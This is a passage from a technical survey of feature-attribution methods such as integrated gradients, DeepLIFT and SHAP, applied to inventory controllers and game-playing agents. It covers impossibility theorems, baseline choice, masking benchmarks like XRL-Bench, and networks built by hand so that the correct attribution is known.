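Sarpong and Commey list attention, group normalization, addition and concatenation among the components that break the match. Addition does not always break it. For example, a network that computes the truck's order as s − ReLU(s − 10), where s is the total need, adds an earlier value back in at the end, and both methods still give (5.71, 4.29). Attention and normalization are more serious because they multiply or divide one input-dependent quantity by another. Attention weights each piece of the input by a number that the network computes from the input, and normalization divides by a measure of spread that every input affects.

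Neither Rescale nor the Linear rule covers a product of two changing quantities, and Shrikumar and colleagues leave the treatment of recurrent networks and maximum operations as open questions. Whoever writes the software has to supply a rule, and the simplest is to use the gradient. For the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), this gives each input a score of 1, whereas integrated gradients gives each one half. The gradient rule's scores add up to 2 although the output rose by only 1, so the completeness check is worth running on DeepLIFT as well.

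## What the axioms do not guarantee

The axioms concern only the model, the input and the baseline. A method can satisfy all of them without answering the more specific questions people often have when they ask for an explanation, such as whether a slightly higher forecast would have led to a larger order, or which inputs predict demand.

Suppose a controller orders regular stock, while a separate team handles promotions. The controller has two inputs: a sales forecast that includes the extra sales expected from promotions, and the number of those extra sales. It orders the forecast minus the extra sales. On the baseline day the forecast is 50 with no promotion, and today it is 100 with 20 extra sales. The order rises from 50 to 80, and integrated gradients attributes 50 to the forecast and −20 to the promotion input.

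If promotions start on random dates, the promotion input has no statistical association with regular demand. It helps only because it removes a disturbance from the forecast. Statisticians call such an input a *suppressor variable*. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists integrated gradients and Shapley values among the many methods that give suppressors nonzero scores, and treats this as a fault. But the controller does subtract the promotion input, so −20 correctly describes what the network uses, though it would mislead someone looking for inputs that predict regular demand.

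### One score, three controllers

In that example, the scores described the network correctly, but the user asked about the data. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that scores can also fail on questions about the network itself.

Consider three controllers that read nothing but the forecast *d*:

$$A(d) = \text{ReLU}(d - 50)$$

$$B(d) = 1.25\,\text{ReLU}(d - 50) - 1.25\,\text{ReLU}(d - 90)$$

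$$C(d) = 1.5\,\text{ReLU}(d - 50) - 2.5\,\text{ReLU}(d - 90)$$

The baseline forecast is 50 and today's is 100.

| Controller | Order at 50 | Order at 90 | Order at 100 | Order at 105 | Score of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 40 | 50 | 55 | 50 |
| B | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| C | 0 | 60 | 50 | 45 | 50 |

With a single input, completeness requires integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley values all to attribute the whole difference of 50 to the forecast. Yet five more units of forecast demand would raise A's order, leave B's unchanged and lower C's.

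Bilodeau and colleagues treat a question like this as a hypothesis test. Let $F_1$ be the set of models for which the answer is yes (here, the order would rise) and $F_0$ the set for which it is no. The user sees the scores and answers by any rule, which may include tossing a coin. The theorem limits how well any such rule can do on the models that are hardest for it:

$$\min_{f \in F_1} P(\text{answers yes}) \;+\; \min_{f \in F_0} P(\text{answers no}) \;\leq\; 1$$

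Someone who answers yes with probability *p* without looking at the scores achieves *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1, so no rule beats guessing by this standard. Among the three controllers, for example, A and C have the same score, so any rule answers yes with the same probability *p* for both. It is right about A with probability *p* and about C with probability 1 − *p*. Knowing the orders on the two days does not help, because those are the same for both too.

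For models with several inputs, the proof needs linearity as well as completeness. Take a model that adds up a separate function of each input, $F(x) = \sum_i f_i(x_i)$. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, show that for a function of one input, completeness and sensitivity(b) force a method to give that input the entire difference. Linearity extends this to the sum, so

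$$A_i = f_i(x_i) - f_i(x'_i)$$

We can give each input any score by changing $f_i$ somewhere between the input's current value and the baseline, while leaving it unchanged near the current value. An input can therefore have a negative score even if increasing it would raise the output, or a score of zero even if small changes to it would have a strong effect.

The construction has two conditions. First, at least part of the baseline must lie outside the neighborhood in question, since otherwise there is no room for the bend. (The theorem also covers a distribution of baselines, in which case completeness refers to the average output over them.) Second, the class of models must be moderately rich, so that a model's behavior near today's input does not determine its behavior elsewhere. Neural networks meet this condition easily, even ones as small as Controller C, which has just two ReLU units.

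DeepLIFT does not satisfy the linearity axiom, because its scores depend on how the network is wired. The construction still applies to it when each input has its own branch and the last layer adds the branches up, because DeepLIFT's completeness within each branch then gives the same formula.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply their results to local behavior of this kind, and also to finding spurious features (inputs that a model should not rely on) and to *algorithmic recourse*. In algorithmic recourse, a person who has received an unfavorable decision wants to know what to change to get a better one.

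### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem shows that the scores cannot be used to answer certain questions reliably. Some summaries overstate this result. Sarpong and Commey describe it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but integrated gradients satisfies them, and the theorem starts from that fact.

A nonzero score from integrated gradients, computed exactly, still proves that the output depends on the input somewhere, because sensitivity(b) requires a score of zero for any input that the model ignores everywhere. A score of zero does not prove that the model ignores the input, because effects along the path can cancel. With DeepLIFT, even a nonzero score does not prove dependence, as the network *f* − *g* showed.

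The theorem also covers only the worst case over models. Controller C exists, but nothing in the theorem implies that training would produce it. Bilodeau and colleagues add a result for averages, which requires an assumption about how likely each model is. Knowledge about a particular controller can also supply some of the information that the scores lack. If its designers ensured that it never orders less when the forecast rises, C is impossible, and a positive score means that the forecast cannot be lowering the order today. The controller could still be B, though, so the user doesn't learn whether the order would rise. If the designers made the order a fixed multiple of the forecast, the score divided by the change in the forecast is that multiple, and the user can calculate the order for any forecast.

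The plain gradient does better than the complete methods on this example. At a forecast of 100 it is 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C, so it correctly distinguishes the three, even though it violates completeness and sensitivity(a). But it measures only the effect of very small changes, and a network's slope may change before the forecast reaches 105. Suppose the slope is 1 at a forecast of 100 and can change by at most β per unit. Then the order at 105 exceeds today's by at least 5 − 12.5β, which guarantees an increase only if β is below 0.4.

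Running the controller at 105 is a more direct way to find out what it does there. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating concretely what the explanation is for, then evaluating the model repeatedly on the cases that the question is about. They show that this simple procedure can outperform many of the more complex attribution methods. The theorem does not apply to it because the user sees outputs from the neighborhood itself. For example, if the order falls in a tenth of the relevant cases, 30 randomly chosen evaluations would miss all of those cases about 4% of the time. The question has to be narrow, though, because testing every combination of a high and a low value for 20 inputs takes about a million evaluations.

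Nobody seems to have published a direct rebuttal. The closest later work is by Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, who reach a related conclusion without fixing a question in advance. They start with every model that the user considers possible and that gives today's output, and discard the ones that would have received a different explanation. The explanation is *informative* if the remaining set is less complex than before. They measure the complexity of a set $\mathcal{G}$ by how well the best model *g* in it can match random labels $s_i$, each +1 or −1, at *n* randomly drawn inputs:

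$$R_n(\mathcal{G}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \frac{s_1\, g(x_1) + \dots + s_n\, g(x_n)}{n}\right]$$

An explanation can rule out some models without narrowing down what the true model does on other inputs. This is the case if the remaining models fit random labels as well as the original set did.

A gradient is informative for linear models because, together with the output at the current input, it determines the whole function. It stops being informative if the linear function can have differentiable ripples added to it, however small. Limiting the size of the gradient is not enough to prevent this; the gradient must also change slowly. SHAP averages the model's outputs over much of the input space, but Günther and colleagues prove that it is still uninformative for decision trees unless their depth is limited. An alternative to restricting the model is to add information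 to the explanation, such as a guarantee that the gradient varies only slowly within a stated distance of the input.

They leave open whether their argument applies to integrated gradients, and suggest that the method might behave differently because its path covers a larger region. For arbitrary smooth models, however, the argument carries over. With two or more input variables, the line from the baseline to the input has no volume, so randomly drawn inputs will miss it. Given any other model with the same output today, one can blend the true model into it inside a thin tube around that line. Along the line, the blend has the true model's gradients and therefore its scores, but at the drawn inputs it behaves like the other model. Any advantage for integrated gradients would have to come from a limit on how sharply the model can change.

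A method can be useful for one decision without being informative in this sense. For example, a gradient shows whether a tiny increase in the forecast would raise today's order, even if it reveals nothing about the rest of the controller.

### The baseline is part of the question

The axioms hold for every baseline, so they cannot help in choosing one. The original stock controller, with its rule max(forecast − stock, 0), shows how much the attributions depend on the baseline. Today the forecast is 100, the stock is 30 and the order is 70. Suppose that on an average day the forecast is 80 and the stock is 60. On the straight lines to today from an all-zero baseline and from the average day, the forecast never falls below the stock. The rule is therefore linear on both lines, and integrated gradients multiplies the change in forecast by 1 and the change in stock by −1. The table also includes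 the earlier quiet day for comparison.

| Baseline | Order at the baseline | Score of the forecast | Score of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros (0, 0) | 0 | 100 | −30 |
| Quiet day (50, 60) | 0 | 43.75 | 26.25 |
| Average day (80, 60) | 20 | 20 | 30 |

Moving the baseline from zero to the average day reverses the ranking and changes the stock's score from negative to positive. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives exactly the same numbers. Both rows are right, because the 30 units on the shelf reduce the order compared with an empty warehouse but are 30 fewer than on an average day, which increases it.

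Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline where the output is close to zero. For an image classifier, a black image is a reasonable example. For a controller, the advice does little to narrow the choice, because an order of zero is a decision like any other and many different states lead to it. The zero state and the quiet day both meet the condition, but they give the stock's score different signs.

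Whether zero is a sensible state depends on what the input measures. Empty shelves are a real and important case for a warehouse, and some bidders in an auction value an item at nothing. But no supplier delivers in zero days, and every product belongs to at least one of the store's categories. The training data included no such states, so the network's output for them is an extrapolation, and any difference measured from that output is too.

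An average baseline can be just as impossible. If a supplier takes either 2 or 10 days, equally often, the average lead time of 6 days never occurs. Even if the baseline and the input are both realistic, integrated gradients may pass through impossible states between them, such as a product that is half umbrella and half sunscreen. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule avoids these intermediate states because it runs the network only at the baseline and the input, but a bad baseline affects it just as much.

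Preprocessing can hide the choice of baseline. Engineers often subtract each input's average and divide by its spread before passing it to the network, so zero then represents the average day. With an all-zeros baseline, the attributions would be (100, −30) for a controller that takes raw numbers and (20, 30) for one that takes rescaled numbers, even though the two place identical orders.

Sarpong and Commey list samples from the training data as another common choice of baseline, along with zeros, averages and references made for a particular kind of input, such as a blurred photograph. Averaging the scores over baselines from real days, as DeepSHAP does, avoids impossible baselines but makes yet another comparison. Suppose the average state is the mean of the quiet day and a busy day with a forecast of 110 and a stock of 60. Against the busy day, today's scores are −10 and 30. Averaged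 over the two days, the scores are 16.9 and 28.1, which add up to 45, whereas the scores against the average state were 20 and 30, which add up to 50. The totals differ because the controller orders 0 on the quiet day and 50 on the busy day, an average of 25, but only 20 in the average state.

Completeness requires choosing a baseline. Without one, a single set of scores would have to add up to both 70, for the quiet-day baseline, and 50, for the average-day baseline. Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that demanding completeness without a baseline leads to a contradiction. A user who wants to know why today's order is unusually large should compare today with ordinary days. A user who wants to know how the order builds up from nothing has a reason to start at zero, if the zero state can occur.

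### Building scores from simple models

Taimeskhanov and Garreau propose to stop choosing axioms first. They object that completeness, sensitivity(b) and linearity together restrict the scores too much. For a smooth model and any reference point $x_0$, every method with these properties gives

$$A(x, F) = \nabla F(x_0) \odot (x - x') + A(x, R)$$

Here ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and *R* is the part of the model that a linear approximation at $x_0$ leaves out. They prove that if *L* limits how fast each score can change as the model's outputs change, the last term has size at most $LdM/2$, where *d* is the number of inputs and *M* is the largest curvature. So for an almost linear model, all these methods give nearly the gradient times the change in the input.

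That extra condition excludes integrated gradients. Adding a ripple of 0.01 · sin(1000(x₁ − x₂)) to a model with two inputs changes no output by more than 0.01. But on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the ripple has a slope of 10 in the first input and −10 in the second, so the model's integrated gradients scores change by 10 and −10. Shapley values with a fixed baseline would change by at most 0.02, because they use only outputs. The bound also becomes useless near the kinks of a ReLU network, where the curvature of a smoothed version grows without limit as the smoothing gets finer.

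Their alternative begins with a model simple enough that the right scores seem obvious. An *indicator function* outputs 1 inside a rectangle and 0 outside it. For inputs between 0 and 1 and a rectangle $(a, b] \times (c, e]$, the first input scores $e - c$ if it lies between *a* and *b*, and 0 otherwise. The second scores $b - a$ if it lies between *c* and *e*. The factor $e - c$ makes the first input's score larger when the rectangle covers nearly every value of the second, because the output then depends almost entirely on the first.

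A fine enough grid of such rectangles, each multiplied by the model's output there, approximates any continuous model. Linearity gives the scores of the sum. As the grid becomes finer, they converge to

$$A_1 = \int_0^1 F(x_1, y)\, dy, \qquad A_2 = \int_0^1 F(y, x_2)\, dy$$

The score of an input is thus the model's average output over all values of the other input, with the scored input held at today's value. In the stock controller, both inputs range from 0 to 100. The forecast scores 50, which is the average order at a forecast of 100 over all stock levels. The stock scores 24.5, which is the average order at a stock of 30 over all forecasts.

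This method replaces the baseline with the assumption that all values are equally likely. Changing the rectangles' starting scores changes the average. Taimeskhanov and Garreau recover averages over the values that are likely given the current input, averages that treat the inputs as independent, and the *partial dependence plot*, a standard tool from 2001 that averages over the other inputs as they occur together in the data. They also recover the coefficients of a linear model. A ReLU network is linear within each of many regions, so the average is a weighted sum of the network's outputs at the regions' centers of mass.

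The framework does not guarantee that an input without influence scores zero or that the scores add up to the output, and both properties matter for tests with known answers. Consider a controller that orders exactly the forecast and ignores the stock. At a forecast of 100, the formula gives the forecast a score of 100 and the stock a score of 50, which is the average order over all forecasts. The scores add up to 150 for an order of 100, and the stock gets a third of the total despite having no influence. Subtracting the average order of 50 from both scores would correct this, giving the forecast 50 and the stock 0, but the framework does not require that step.

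This framework keeps only the linearity axiom and adds a continuity condition, under which models with nearly identical outputs must have nearly identical scores. A classical theorem of analysis implies that every method meeting both conditions is a weighted average of the model's outputs, with weights that may be negative. The ripple shows that integrated gradients and the plain gradient both break the continuity condition, for the same reason. DeepLIFT also falls outside the framework, because its scores depend on more than the outputs.

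The user still has to choose the weights. For linear models, Taimeskhanov and Garreau work out which weights recover the most inputs that the model uses. They acknowledge that this requires a known answer and that the best weights generally differ from model to model. A precise question can determine the weights instead. For the controllers A, B and C, a weight of 1 on the output at 105 and −1 on the output at 100 gives scores of 5, 0 and −5. Computing each score takes two runs of the controller, the direct evaluation that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

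## Tests used when no known answer exists

When there is no known answer, people usually run a second attribution method to see whether it gives similar scores, or hide the high-ranking inputs to see whether the network's output changes. A misleading ranking can pass either check.

### Agreement between methods

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* reports interviews with 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They counted it as disagreement when the methods picked different top inputs, ranked them in a different order or gave them opposite signs. Almost nobody expected the scores to match. In a separate survey, 24 data scientists saw pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of the responses, they fell back on an arbitrary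 rule, such as trusting a favorite method, or did not know what to do.

People tend to trust an explanation more when different methods agree on it. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) used DeepLIFT to explain a network that marks brief disruptions of sleep from dozens of body signals recorded overnight. The network is a detector, not an agent, but the comparison is still useful. They compared DeepLIFT's results with GradientSHAP's on one randomly chosen event from one patient. GradientSHAP adds a little noise to the input, picks a random baseline, takes the gradient at a random point on the line between the noisy input and the baseline, and multiplies it by the difference between the two. Averaged over many draws, this comes close to integrated gradients with many baselines.

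When Kraft and colleagues added up each signal's positive scores over time, the two methods ranked the signals almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.93. But within most signals, the scores at individual moments correlated only weakly. Two methods can give a signal the same total even if they place its importance at different seconds. The pulse signal ranked second in DeepLIFT's results over all the events in the study, but on this event it had the lowest moment-by-moment agreement of any signal. Explaining why the network marked this event requires the scores at individual moments rather than the totals.

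Both methods also used the same baseline, random noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Kraft and colleagues had scaled the derived signals to lie between 0 and 1, so about two-thirds of the baseline values for those signals were outside the possible range. They acknowledge that the baseline may distort the scores of some signals. Checking whether the two methods agree cannot reveal such a distortion, because it affects both.

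A small controller shows how far this can go. It reads a demand forecast *d* and the supplier's lead time *L* in days, and orders

$$a = d + 30\,\text{ReLU}(2 - L)$$

The supplier never delivers in less than two days, so the order always equals the forecast. The network learned the second term, which depends on lead time, by accident in a region without training data. For a forecast of 50 and a lead time of 5, with a baseline of all zeros, integrated gradients gives the forecast a score of 50 and the lead time a score of −60. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives the same scores, as it must in a network with one nonlinear layer, and so do Shapley values, because the two terms are added together. All three methods give lead time the largest score in magnitude, although no lead time that can occur changes the order. The scores correctly describe the difference from the baseline, but the baseline's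 lead time of zero never occurs.

Sarpong and Commey argue that comparing two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a baseline, a path and a way of hiding inputs. Otherwise, a disagreement may only reflect differences in those choices. Checking whether the methods agree is still useful for catching software mistakes or an integral computed with too few steps.

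### Masking tests

A masking test compares the scores with the network's behavior instead of with other scores. In its most common form, called *deletion*, it works like this:

1. Score the inputs for one decision and rank them.
2. Replace the top-ranked input with a mask value, such as zero, and run the network again.
3. Record the output, then mask the next input as well, and continue until none is left.
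4. Plot the output against the number of masked inputs and measure the area under the curve.

*Deletion* masks the top-ranked inputs first. If the ranking is good, the model's output should fall early, which makes the area under the output curve small. *Insertion* starts from a fully masked input and restores the top-ranked inputs first, so a large area is good. The results are compared with those of a random ranking.

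The mask value has the same influence here as the baseline has on the scores. The original stock controller orders 70 units today, for a forecast of 100 and a stock of 30. Its integrated gradients scores for the two inputs were 100 and −30 against a baseline of zeros, and 20 and 30 against the average day. Now mask one input at a time:

| Mask value | Change when the forecast is masked | Change when the stock is masked | Ranking that wins |
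|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 70 | 30 | Forecast first |
| Average day (80, 60) | 20 | 30 | Stock first |

Each set of scores outperforms the others when the masking value equals the baseline used to compute it. A benchmark that masks with zeros therefore favors methods that use a baseline of zeros, whether or not zero is a sensible comparison.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves that the choice of mask can decide which attribution method scores best, even for a linear model. Setting an input to zero changes the output by the input's coefficient times its value. This equals the input's integrated gradients score against a baseline of zeros, so integrated gradients is optimal under zero masks. If the mask instead adds random noise between 0 and 1, the average change is half the coefficient, whatever the input's value, and the plain gradient is optimal. For example,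 a controller might order the forecast plus 20 units for every shop with a promotion. With a forecast of 100 and two promotions, setting the forecast to zero changes the order by 100 and setting the number of promotions to zero changes it by 40, but adding noise to them changes it by an average of 0.5 and 10 respectively.

Some tests check the size of the scores as well as their order. One such measure is *infidelity*, which Sarpong and Commey credit to Yeh and co-authors. It draws random changes δ to the input and compares the drop in output that the scores predict with the real one:

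$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_\delta\Big[\big(\delta^\top A - (F(x) - F(x-\delta))\big)^2\Big]$$

Here *A* holds scores per unit of input. For any distribution of changes, a formula gives the scores with the lowest infidelity:

$$A^* = \mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^\top]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\,(F(x)-F(x-\delta))\big]$$

Suppose we test the truck controller from earlier by setting one shop's need to zero at a time. The optimal scores are then the removal effects of 4 and 2 divided by the needs of 8 and 6, or 0.5 per pallet for the first shop and 0.33 for the second. Integrated gradients gives 0.71 per pallet for both and does worse on the test, even though its scores account for all ten pallets and the optimal scores account for only six. The test measures how close a method comes to the answer implied by the test's choice of changes.

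### XRL-Bench

The most relevant benchmark for decision models is *XRL-Bench* (2024), by Xiong, Hu and colleagues at the game company NetEase. They trained agents for six games. The agents read a list of numbers in Cart Pole (4 inputs), Lunar Lander (8), Flappy Bird (12) and the commercial basketball game Dunk City Dynasty (520), and they read the screen in Breakout and Pong.

The paper compares seven methods on the number-based games. Integrated gradients, DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP use the network's internals. Perturbation Saliency (PS), SARFA and TabularLIME alter inputs and measure how the output changes. TabularSHAP, which the paper introduces, trains a set of decision trees to imitate the agent and computes Shapley values for the trees. Trees that imitate the agent well make the same choices, but when inputs are correlated they may base those choices on different inputs.

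Xiong and colleagues use five metrics, and average the first four over every number *k* of altered inputs:

- *AIM* masks the *k* most important inputs with zeros and counts how often the action stays the same. Lower is better.
- *AUM* masks the *k* least important inputs instead. Higher is better.
- *PGI* adds a little random noise to the *k* most important inputs and measures the average change in the output. Higher is better.
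- *PGU* adds the noise to the *k* least important inputs. Lower is better.
- *RIS* is the largest relative change in the scores per relative change in the input. Lower means more stable.

The results for Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, are:

| Method | AIM ↓ | AUM ↑ | PGI ↑ | PGU ↓ | RIS ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.134 | 0.960 | 0.452 | 0.522 | 30.7 |
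| Integrated gradients | 0.260 | 0.837 | 0.654 | 0.311 | 13.7 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.268 | 0.827 | 0.655 | 0.312 | 18.5 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.377 | 0.740 | 0.651 | 0.324 | 21.1 |
| PS | 0.556 | 0.574 | 0.411 | 0.569 | 54.7 |
| SARFA | 0.602 | 0.558 | 0.503 | 0.569 | 54.2 |
| TabularLIME | 0.613 | 0.564 | 0.646 | 0.329 | 34.1 |

Under zero masks, TabularSHAP ranks first in seven of the eight AIM and AUM comparisons across the four number-based games. Under noise, it does worse than chance. Noise on the inputs it ranked as important (PGI) changed the output less than noise on the inputs it ranked as unimportant (PGU), whereas a random ranking would give both measures the same expected value.

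In Flappy Bird, integrated gradients has the opposite problem. Its PGI of 3.10 is the best of the seven methods and far above its PGU of 1.74, so its ranking is informative under noise. But replacing the inputs it ranked as important with zeros left the action unchanged more often (0.609) than replacing those it ranked as unimportant (0.511), which is again worse than chance. Every other method except TabularSHAP also did worse than chance on this masking test. Xiong and colleagues had ranked the inputs by both signed and absolute score and reported the better result, so these are the more favorable figures.

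The paper attributes TabularSHAP's average results under noise to the uncertainty of perturbations. Another explanation is that AIM and AUM measure whether the action changes, while PGI and PGU measure how much the network's numerical output changes. In Lunar Lander that change is around 5, which is too large for a difference between probabilities, so the output there must be an estimated value. The conflict could come from the masks, the output or both.

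It is also unclear whether the mask matched the methods' baselines, because the paper reports only that every method ran with its default settings. Integrated gradients commonly uses zeros as its default baseline, while DeepSHAP normally takes a sample of data. If those baselines were used here, the zero masks favored integrated gradients over DeepSHAP. The results show no consistent advantage, since integrated gradients has the better AIM in Cart Pole and Dunk City Dynasty, and DeepSHAP in Lunar Lander and Flappy Bird. But masks drawn from the data could change the order of the two and the size of TabularSHAP's lead.

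DeepSHAP has the best stability in three of the six games and integrated gradients in two. But stability is weak evidence of correctness. A method that always returned the same scores would have a perfect RIS of zero, even though scores should change when a network switches from relying on one input to relying on another.

Xiong and colleagues offer better evidence from their work on bots for *Naraka: Bladepoint*, a NetEase action game. One bot kept attacking twice before using a special skill, when one attack was enough. TabularSHAP attributed the delay mainly to an input that marked the skill as unavailable. The engineers found a bug that set this input incorrectly, and after they fixed it, the bots learned the correct combination. This is only one success, but the fix confirmed the explanation.

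### Randomizing the weights

Another test checks only whether the scores depend on what the network has learned. The experimenter replaces the trained weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output layer backward, and recomputes the scores after each layer. If the scores barely change, they cannot be describing the trained network.

Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, ran this check on agents that play Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, using 1,000 screens from each game. They tested five methods that alter parts of the screen and produce a *saliency map*, an image showing each pixel's score. The maps from Noise Sensitivity, a popular method designed for such agents, depended little on the output layer, although that layer determines which action the agent takes.

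Noise Sensitivity blurs a patch of the screen *I* to get *I′* and scores the patch by the change in the Q-values of all actions together:

$$S = \tfrac12\,\lVert q(I) - q(I')\rVert^2$$

The output layer multiplies the values in the layer below it by a matrix of weights. If those weights are random, the squared change in the outputs is on average proportional to the squared change in the layer below. So a patch that strongly affects the layer below can get a high score whatever the output weights are. When Huber and colleagues used only the chosen action's Q-value, the scores depended much more on the output layer. Replacing the blur with black patches made hardly any difference.

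According to Sarpong and Commey, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule passed this check in 2018 tests by Julius Adebayo and co-authors. The plain gradient also passed, even though it is zero at saturated inputs. A method can pass with incorrect scores. For example, if we reversed the sign of every integrated gradients score, the scores would still change with the weights.

### Explaining the action or the value

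Huber and colleagues also ran insertion tests, revealing about 1.2% of the screen at a time. They measured two outputs. One was the Q-value of the chosen action, which mostly reflects how good the agent considers its situation. The other was the *advantage*, the Q-value minus the average over all actions:

$$A(I,a) = q(I,a) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_b q(I,b)$$

DeepLIFT's correction for logits works the same way. Occlusion Sensitivity is a simple method that covers patches of the screen with black, while SARFA scores a patch by its effect on the chosen action relative to the others. With black masks, Occlusion Sensitivity beat SARFA on the Q-value in all four games, but SARFA did better on the advantage in all four. In Pac-Man, Occlusion Sensitivity scored 3.08 on the Q-value and SARFA scored 0.83. On the advantage, they scored 1.23 and 1.70 respectively.

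In the Pac-Man maps that Huber and colleagues examined, SARFA never highlighted the score display, while all the other methods frequently did. The display gives a lot of information about how well the game is going but none about where to move next, so it belongs in an explanation of the value but not of the action. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT were not among the five methods, but they also need a target output, so the same distinction applies to them.

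The experiment also shows how much a matching mask is worth. These are the Q-value results for Occlusion Sensitivity in Pac-Man, with two colors of patch, next to random maps:

| Mask used by the test | Black patches | Gray patches | Random maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 3.08 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Random colors | 0.54 | 2.98 | 0.85 |

Changing only the color of the patch moves the method from far above random to below random, and changing the test's mask reverses the result.

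### Inputs the network has never seen

Training never constrained the network's behavior on off-distribution inputs, which are unlike anything in the training data. If the output changes after masking, the network may have lost information it uses, or it may be reacting to a strange input. In the lead-time example, masking the lead time with zero raises the order from 50 to 110, while masking the forecast lowers it to 0. The test therefore confirms that lead time matters most, but only because a lead time of zero represents a supplier who delivers instantly. If the mask were six days, the order would not change.

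A mask can add things to a screen as well as remove them. Black is close to the background in most Atari games, so a black patch mostly deletes objects, but a gray patch adds a new one. Huber and colleagues found that their agents sometimes valued a completely masked screen more highly than the original. The researchers divided each Q-value by that of the original screen, so a score of 3.08 suggests that the agent valued partly masked screens at about three times the original on average. A method can therefore get a high insertion score by finding screens that the agent overrates.

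Insertion rankings can look stable for the same reason. Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier and found that the deletion ranking changed greatly with the mask, while the insertion ranking hardly changed. But 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, so the stable ranking mostly reflected how quickly a method restored images similar to that data. None of the masks they tested both removed the information and kept the images realistic. They propose building a mask for each network, using an image for which the features in the network's second-to-last layer are zero. This improves the trade-off between removing information and keeping images realistic.

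Sara Hooker and co-authors proposed a different solution, *remove and retrain*, or ROAR. They mask the top-ranked inputs throughout the training data, train a new network on the masked data, and compare its accuracy with that of a network trained after random masking. Because both networks are trained on masked data, a larger loss of accuracy from masking the top-ranked inputs should mean that those inputs carried information. Sarpong and Commey consider ROAR one of the more defensible tests, but say its main limitation is the amount of computation required, since each level of masking requires another round of training.

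A more basic limitation is that the test examines a new network, so it measures whether the task requires an input rather than whether the original network used it. For example, the stock controller had learned to use last week's sales and ignore the forecast, so a correct attribution ranks sales first. If we remove sales and retrain, the new controller learns to use the forecast and performs at least as well, and the test marks the correct attribution as a failure. The masks can also leak information. If a method ranks the promotion input first only on days with a promotion, the new network can detect the promotion from the masked value.

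Retraining an agent adds another complication because the new policy visits different states. Researchers can instead hide inputs during the original training, as some have done with Connect Four agents, or change the game only in ways its rules allow.

Recent work has made the doubts about masking more specific but has not settled how well it works. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) finds that existing masking tests for image classifiers often have difficulty distinguishing valid attribution methods from randomly generated maps. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, a 2023 workshop paper, described conflicts between such tests on tabular data. Researchers still use these tests. For example, *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) compares methods on 1,000 images by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area. It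 uses two kinds of mask because the result is known to depend on such settings.

For decision models, nobody seems to have checked whether the methods with the best masking scores also come closest to a known answer. A simple check would be to rank the methods by masking score and by error on a network where each input's true share is known, then compare the two rankings.

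## Models built so that the right answer is known

Researchers have compared masking scores with known answers for image networks. This comparison needs a network whose use of each input is certain. A network trained on invented data may not use all the features chosen to determine the label, even if it makes no mistakes, so researchers can't assume that those features are the right answer.

### Full accuracy from part of the picture

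Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, show this with a dataset of only two images. One has a rectangle in the center and a smaller one at the top left edge. The other has a round object in the center and another at the lower right edge. A network trained to tell the two images apart did so with 100% accuracy. Its accuracy was still 100% when it was shown only the edge objects, but fell to 50%, no better than guessing, when it was shown only the central ones. A benchmark that counted both objects as the right answer would penalize an attribution method for leaving out the central object, even if the network had never used it.

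The test shows that the edge objects are enough for the network to tell the images apart, but it can't establish that the network completely ignored the central objects, as Zhang and colleagues conclude, or that those objects deserve a score of zero. Suppose a network tells two images apart by answering "first" when a total is positive. The total starts at 2. The edge object adds 3 in the first image and subtracts 3 in the second, and the central object likewise adds or subtracts 1. The network gets both full images right (6 and −2) and both edge-only images right (5 and −1). But it answers "first" for both center-only images (3 and 1), so its accuracy on them is 50% even though the central object always affects the total.

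### Setting the weights by hand

To be certain, Zhang and colleagues chose the network's weights themselves. Their main network names the most common of four colors in an image. The image has a dark gray background, (20, 20, 20) in red, green and blue, and four patches, each speckled with its own color. The network works in three steps:

1. For each of the four colors, a detector outputs 1 at every pixel of exactly that color and 0 elsewhere.
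2. Further layers count the detected pixels, and each count becomes the logit of its color.
3. The network converts the logits into probabilities.

The detectors consist of ordinary ReLU units. For whole numbers, the first function below is 1 if *x* is greater than *i*, and the second is 1 only if *x* equals *N*:

$$I_{>i}(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x-i) - \text{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

$$I_N(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\big)$$

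A color detector adds three of these, one each for red, green and blue, then subtracts 2 and applies another ReLU, so it responds only if all three match.

The known answer follows from the design. Each pixel of the winning color counts for the decision (+1), each pixel of another patch color counts against it (−1), and the background counts for nothing (0). Zhang and colleagues scale the attribution scores $a_j$ to lie between −1 and 1 and compare them with the known values $g_j$:

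$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |a_j|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |g_j|}$$

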